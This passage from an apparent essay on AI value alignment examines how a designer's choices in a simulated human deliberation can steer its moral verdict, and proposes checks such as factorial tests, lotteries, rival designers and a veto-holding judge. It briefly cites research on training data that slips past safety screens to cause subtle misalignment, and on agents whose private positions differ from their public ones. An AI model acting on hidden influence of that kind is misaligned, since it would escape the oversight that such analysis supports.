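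*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) classifies paternalism by whether the person being helped is mistaken by a standard within her own point of view, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, or by a standard outside it. A designer applies the deliberators' own standard if she removes video games because they want to concentrate, but an outside standard if she removes scripture because she thinks religion is false. In a simulated deliberation, though, the process is meant to find the ideal self, so the designer can't consult it beforehand. She can appeal only to what people want now, and some of them want to keep both the games and the scripture.

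To test Dai's pessimism, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described a deliberately crude plan. An AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years asks them what to do next. They can settle some questions then and leave the rest for another century.

Dai thought 10,000 of the sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth might give a reasonable answer. But the original 10,000 would be dead before the answer came, so the result would depend on whether they could pass on their abilities. The box would also attract attacks from other AIs, which would only need to get one manipulative message inside.

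Christiano asked much less of the deliberators. He thought that one person thinking for a day would do fine, and that ten people thinking for ten days would do better. In his view, they only need to make some progress, particularly in finding ways to become wiser without losing their values, and don't need to solve philosophy. The box could grow into a small city and then a small country. He argued that its inhabitants run about the same risk of going wrong as people deliberating anywhere else, and asked whether Dai was really more pessimistic about them than about the society outside.

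Dai wanted people who could eventually solve all the important problems, including hard ones nobody has thought of yet, because in Taylor's plan everyone outside the box is dead. He also wanted people who would not use their enormous power until they knew how. He asked how many would vote to go back into the box for a second century. Christiano thought many would, if life inside kept improving. Dai had assumed the box lacked the technology to enhance people's minds. The two eventually dropped the example, which Christiano said was leading them in circles.

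Another participant raised a difficulty for Christiano's low bar. In philosophy, people who think for a day may formulate different values from people who think for ten years, rather than work on the same problem with less skill. Progress from the one-day values would then lead to different conclusions, however long it continued.

Christiano's comparison is still important because it is unfair to reject a simulation for its designer's influence on people when parents, schools and advertisers influence everyone outside it, usually with less care. A simulation might even be safer than a world full of persuasive AI.

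But even if every environment is equally risky, the consequences can differ. Suppose that any environment, designed or not, has a 20% chance of leading its people permanently astray. If 50 separate societies reflect independently, about ten go wrong, and the other 40 can argue with them. If one simulation decides for everybody, there is a 20% chance that everybody goes wrong together. If nobody corrects anybody else, the average loss is a fifth in both cases, but only the separate societies leave someone who could correct the mistake. This advantage would shrink if the outside world became less varied, for example because most people took advice from the same few AI models.

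The comparison with ordinary life helps someone decide whether to run a simulated deliberation at all, but the argument against neutrality is about which environment to use. A designer who has already decided to run one may have two environments that are each as safe as ordinary life, one returning A and the other B, and the comparison gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

In another discussion, Dai described two ways to become confident in a method of deliberation. One is to understand what good reasoning is. The other is to define good reasoning as whatever a group of people would conclude in an ideally safe and supportive environment, and then show that the method gives similar results. Someone who takes the second way must define "ideally supportive", and so faces the designer's problem again.

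Christiano replied that an AI needs to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. It doesn't need to share the values they would reach after reflection. Nobody would have to choose one environment for everyone in advance, and people who dislike one way of reflecting could try another. But the AI would still be part of their surroundings, so they would have to watch for the same problem as the group with the simplicity-loving adviser, and judge its help partly by standards it had taught them.

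## Measuring and limiting the designer's influence

A designer who can't build a neutral environment can still measure how much her choices affect the verdict and accept limits on those choices. Most available methods work well against deliberate steering but less well against assumptions that nobody has noticed.

### Publishing the design

The simplest precaution is for the designer to publish the environment before running it, along with the alternatives she rejected and her reasons. For example, she might write that she put books about poverty first because they were published first, and that she considered starting with books about the future. Readers can then check the dates and ask why publication order should matter.

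Listing rejected alternatives exposes only the choices the designer knows she is making. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes choices that researchers have hardly examined when they use AI models in place of survey respondents. For example, a researcher can show the model a whole questionnaire at once, one group of questions at a time, or each question separately. Someone who has never thought of separating the questions won't list that as a rejected alternative.

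Reviewers can also read everything in the library and still misjudge its effect. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small AI model misaligned. Training a model is different from giving a person books, but in both cases each item may look harmless while the collection has an effect that no reviewer expected. To find such effects, someone has to change the environment and see whether the verdict changes.

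### A factorial test of two design choices

A factorial test runs every combination of several design choices multiple times. Suppose the designer is undecided about whether the deliberators should read about poverty or future generations first, and whether they should deliberate for 100 or 500 years. She runs each of the four possible environments 50 times, starting with the same people but varying chance events such as who speaks first. The table shows invented results, where B is again the verdict that counts everyone equally whenever they live.

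| Length | B wins, poverty first | B wins, future first | Effect of putting the future first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | +60 points |
| 500 years | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | +20 points |

The average effect of reading order is (60 + 20) ÷ 2, or 40 percentage points. B wins 50% of the shorter deliberations and 40% of the longer ones, so the extra time lowers its chances by 10 points. The interaction measures how much one choice changes the effect of the other. Here it is 20 − 60, or −40 points, because reading order matters much less in the longer deliberations.

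Some of these differences could be due to chance. If B wins a share p of n runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 6 percentage points for 10 wins in 50. Combining the four environments gives a standard error of about 6 points for each average effect and 12 for the interaction. True values within about two standard errors of an estimate are reasonably compatible with the results.

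The designer can also calculate how much of the variation among the 200 verdicts is due to chance. She scores B as 1 and A as 0, which gives an average of 0.45. The squared distances of the verdicts from that average add up to 49.5. Reading order moves the average 0.2 in either direction, so it accounts for 200 × 0.2², or 8. Length accounts for 0.5 and the interaction for 2. The remaining 39 comes from differences between runs of the same environment.

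| Source of variation | Effect on B, in points | Compatible range | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the future first | +40 | 28 to 52 | 16% |
| Deliberating for 500 years | −10 | −22 to 2 | 1% |
| Interaction | −40 | −64 to −16 | 4% |
| Chance | | | 79% |

The design has a large effect on the verdict, although the last column makes it look unimportant. A designer who has settled on 100 years can still raise B's chances from 20% to 80% by changing the reading order. Chance accounts for most of the variation because every verdict is either A or B, so verdicts still vary considerably in an environment that favours B four times out of five.

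Changing the reading order shifts the verdict by much more than chance can explain, even though the same people read the same books and every environment is admissible. This pattern shows hidden influence. If the designer described the order as a matter of filing, she hid a choice that affects values. The effect of length may be due to chance, and she would need about four times as many runs to halve the uncertainty.

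If B instead won about 95% of the time in all four environments, neither design choice would matter much. If it won about half the time in all four, the design choices would again have little effect, but whoever supplied the random numbers could decide the verdict. A choice could also have opposite effects that average to zero, as with the secret ballots earlier, but here the interaction would reveal them.

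The designer needs to run each environment more than once. With one run each, she would have four results from which to calculate four numbers (the overall average, two effects and an interaction) and nothing left for estimating chance variation. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes the same problem in a comparison of 16 ways to build a small language model, where the researchers addressed it by running every version at least twice. In the invented example, a single run of each environment would show no effect of reading order, or an effect in the wrong direction, about a third of the time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which researchers who collect one answer per prompt may attribute ordinary randomness to the prompt.

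The test raises a moral problem if the deliberators are conscious. With 100 people in each run, these 200 runs would contain six million years of life. A designer might instead have an AI predict the results, or run the test on simpler software, but then she would not be measuring her design's influence on the deliberators she plans to use.

### What tests of simulated groups add

Nobody has run a factorial test on emulated people, but researchers have developed useful methods for groups of language models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to a simulation's design from changes to how that design is presented. Changing who can see whose messages is a design change. Rewriting a character description as a bulleted list changes only the presentation, so a conclusion that depends on the formatting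 is hard to defend.

They tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers gave two AI players the same description, either in plain prose or as a list, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, the list lowered the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same change in format shifted the rate by about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the players saw the history of the game had only small effects. A designer would have had trouble predicting these results, and one who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format was safe to ignore.

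A designer also needs to know how often a verdict changes when the same setup is run again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that when four models were given the same everyday dilemmas three times, each model's verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of them. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, while retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%, well above it.

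Those models are now old. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), letting newer models reason before answering reversed between 1% and 9% of their verdicts. Adding reasoning is a different change from retelling the story, so this result doesn't establish whether newer models are steadier when someone retells it.

Testing one alternative wording is not enough to show how wording affects the results. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60% of one model's runs stated that the model needed an instruction. Two rewordings with the same meaning changed this to 0% and 100%, with ten runs of each version. A researcher who tried only one rewording would have seen a large effect but could have misjudged its direction. Rewording can also accidentally change other things, such as length. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*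 (2026) used a paraphrase with the same number of words as the original and tested a change of order separately.

The measurements should include what deliberators think in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), two AI agents gave an off-the-record position before each public statement, and only the public statements went into the shared conversation. A designer could use this method to find out whether an environment changes people's minds or only what they are willing to say. For the method to work, emulated people would have to believe their private answers were really private.

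A deterministic program, such as Leake's insulated goal-program, returns the same verdict every time, even if a slight change in its details would produce a different one. A designer should therefore vary the random numbers and other small details before calling the verdict stable. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, had five AI agents debate health financing for 20 rounds, and confirmed that they could replay the debate exactly. They then slightly disturbed the model's internal calculations at points where it had almost chosen a different word. They continued the debate in 15 selected cases where this changed the text, and three ended in a different decision. Because they picked these cases deliberately, the result shows that small disturbances can change a decision, but not how often they do.

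Full factorial tests quickly become too large, since each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of environments. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) studied simulated social networks with a method that needs fewer runs. Their seven design choices allowed 1,024 combinations, but they ran 595 simulations, randomizing the settings so that every run helped estimate the average effect of every choice. Because they tested many choices against many measures, they counted a result as significant only if chance would produce one like it at most once in a thousand times. The choice of language model mattered most, while adding a biased news account had no measurable effect. *Bias Cascade* (2026) likewise found that a simulation's success in reproducing human experiments depended on the model and the wording, but not on the number of simulated people or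 the background information.

Random sampling can miss rare combinations. If only one of 1,024 environments returned B, 595 random draws would miss it 56% of the time. Even if they included it, a single B among 595 verdicts would look like chance. A designer who knew about that environment could still choose it.

Agreement between environments may also come from something they all share. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews nine studies that measured how much simulated people differ from one another, and only two found as much variety as among real people. The lack of variety appeared with many models and designs. If a designer used similar software for all her deliberators, they might return A from every environment because the software leans towards A.

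### Committing to a design in advance

A designer who tests four environments also learns which one gives her the verdict she wants. To keep her from using this knowledge, a rule could require her to commit to a design before anyone can predict its verdict. She would publish every detail, and an independent group would keep the official copy. If she could not predict the verdicts at all, her preference for a particular verdict would not make it more likely.

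Advance commitment rules out the tests that reveal hidden influence. A designer could avoid this problem by committing instead to how she will use the results. Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" on which researchers state their claim, list the changes they will test, and say in advance what results would show that the claim holds up. After testing, they classify the claim as robust, true only under certain conditions, dependent on details of implementation, or inconclusive. A designer could similarly promise that if reading order shifts the verdict by more than 10 points, the AI will treat the question as unsettled. She would have to defend that threshold, but she couldn't choose it to suit the results.

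She could also run the tests on practice questions that the AI will never use. This keeps the real verdict secret, but the results might not carry over, since reading order might matter a great deal for population ethics and hardly at all for the practice questions.

Committing to a design early does least to limit the designer's influence when anyone can predict a choice's effects without running the simulation, as with a mostly utilitarian library. It also preserves early mistakes, such as the omission of a new study on pain in fish. Each later correction gives the designer another chance to steer the result, so somebody else should approve it.

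### Choosing by lot

The designer could instead list the admissible environments and draw one at random. Yudkowsky planned to choose the random numbers in his program this way.

A lottery prevents the designer from picking her favourite environment from the list. In the earlier example of 32 environments, it gives B a 37.5% chance. She must not be able to repeat the draw, though, because if she favoured B, one secret redraw would raise its chance to 61%. Having someone else make the draw in public would be safer.

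A lottery can't correct a biased list, and an environment with a serious undetected fault has the same chance of being drawn as any other. It would therefore be sensible to test the environments first and draw only from those that pass. If the originals object to the gamble, the AI could give A and B weights of 62.5% and 37.5% and look for a policy that does reasonably well by both. But these weights would depend on the list as much as the lottery's odds do.

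### Rival designers

People with opposing values are likely to notice different things. Bostrom's member of the Taliban and Swedish humanist could each design an environment for the same deliberators, and each would probably find faults in the other's library that its designer considered normal. If the deliberators still endorsed a ban on torture in both environments, this would be better evidence that the result doesn't depend on the designer's values than agreement among 32 environments by one designer.

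On other questions, the rival designers would probably get different verdicts, and someone would have to combine them. If the rivals expect a negotiation, each has a reason to design an extreme environment and compromise later. They may also share assumptions, such as that the verdict should be a utility function or that fish don't need a representative. Whoever appoints the rivals decides which disagreements are represented, since even two utilitarians who disagree only about animals would count as rivals.

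Having one designer write two environments and her rival choose between them would not limit the first designer's influence if she could predict their verdicts, because she could write two that both return the verdict she wants. The similar method for dividing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses, is fair because a bigger piece for one leaves less for the other.

Yudkowsky suggests a version that a designer can carry out alone. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then follows that advice himself. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless because they would ignore him, just as an atheist American programmer would ignore their advice to implement the Quran. Each side is left with advice that the other might accept, such as consulting all of humanity. This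 is a good test for favouritism, but it relies on the designer's idea of what opponents would accept, which may be wrong.

### Letting the deliberators amend the design

The deliberators can also help if the designer shows them the published design and lets them change it. They may discover, for example, that the AI's summaries leave out objections they need. But the design may have shaped the standards they use to judge it, so their approval doesn't prove that the changes have reduced its influence.

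A second factorial test could help show whether letting groups amend their own environments reduces the effect of reading order. After each group makes its amendments, the designer runs the amended versions with fresh copies of the original deliberators, who know nothing about the first verdicts. If the effect of reading order falls from 40 points to 10, the amendments have removed most of it. If it stays at 40, the groups have probably approved what they were used to. If it rises to 60, the groups have made their environments more partisan, perhaps because those that favoured B removed the books that supported A.

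A fall to 10 points wouldn't always be an improvement, because every group might have handed its decisions to the same persuasive adviser. Requiring a supermajority for amendments would protect the designer's original choices.

### The last judge

The originals could get the final say. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. The judge could stop the AI but not edit its plans, because he thinks anyone who could adjust the outcome in detail would be taking over the world.

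A judge would catch an obviously monstrous verdict, even if nobody could find the fault in the environment that produced it. But a judge today might also reject a real moral improvement. Yudkowsky asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

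He gives a hard example in which the extrapolated wishes of humanity require that infants develop in whatever way their own minds would take them, even if they never become anything like adult humans. The judge sees weeping parents and learned philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. How the designer presents the case could easily determine the decision. A judge who reads the philosophy first may see the parents' grief as a sad but necessary cost.

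A judge also can't remove hidden influence over which acceptable verdict the AI gets. If verdicts A and B would both pass, the designer's choice of environment still decides between them.

If a rejection leads to another attempt, a judge can use the off switch to influence which outcome wins. Suppose a judge secretly wants B and rejects every A, and the designer picks a new environment at random each time. B has a 37.5% chance of winning with one attempt, 76% with three and more than 99.9% with sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow programmers about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). He thinks anyone should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen.

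He also has to say what should happen after a rejection. He suggests options such as extrapolating from an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. Each of these would be a new choice of values. Stopping avoids that choice, and he argues that it would leave humanity no worse off than before. That may be false if a less careful project is about to finish its own AI, and he accepts that continuing might then be better than stopping.

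Letting all the originals vote would give less power to one person's taste. But billions of people would need a summary of the verdict, and the designer or someone else would have to write it, set the threshold for rejection, and decide how long people have to study it.

### Who chooses the tests

Each of these safeguards involves further choices. Someone has to pick the factors for the test, the environments for the lottery and their weights, the rival designers, and the judge. Another committee could make these decisions, but someone would have to appoint it.

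Yudkowsky's own answer is to have the AI survey possible starting points for its own process and the end points they lead to, then extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one obviously stood out as best. But the AI would need a method for extrapolating those philosophers' views, and the programmers would have to supply the first one.

This regress sometimes leaves the designer with less power than she had at the start, but not always. Suppose she wants B. She can make B certain by picking the environment herself. If a lottery picks it from a list she writes, she can still make B certain by listing only the 12 environments that return B.

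Now suppose rival groups have nominated all 32 environments, and she can't remove any of them but may add up to eight of her own. The most she can do for B is add eight that return it, which raises its chance to 20 out of 40, or 50%. If she adds eight that return A instead, B's chance falls to 12 out of 40, or 30%. Her additions can now change B's chance by 20 percentage points instead of 100.

Someone other than the designer has to set the limit of eight environments. A designer who wants B can raise its chance to 44% with a limit of four and to 58% with a limit of 16. If the person who sets the limit has to choose between 4 and 16, that choice can change B's chance by 14 percentage points. Influence shrinks at each level here because each person works within bounds that she can't change. If the person setting the limit could abolish it, the designer could add as many environments as she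 liked and make B almost certain again.

To measure how much the choice of team affects the result, ten independent teams could each write a list of admissible environments without seeing any verdicts. If the resulting chances of B all fell between 35% and 40%, it would hardly matter which team wrote the final list. If they ranged from 10% to 90%, whoever appointed the team would have most of the power that the designer gave up.

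The safeguards can therefore greatly reduce deliberate steering if different people control the list, the draw and the veto, because a dishonest designer would need several of them to cooperate. They do much less about an assumption that everyone shares. If all ten teams assume that deliberators should spend their time reading and arguing, and none considers having them farm, raise children or care for the sick, every list will contain that bias and the teams' results may agree closely because of it.
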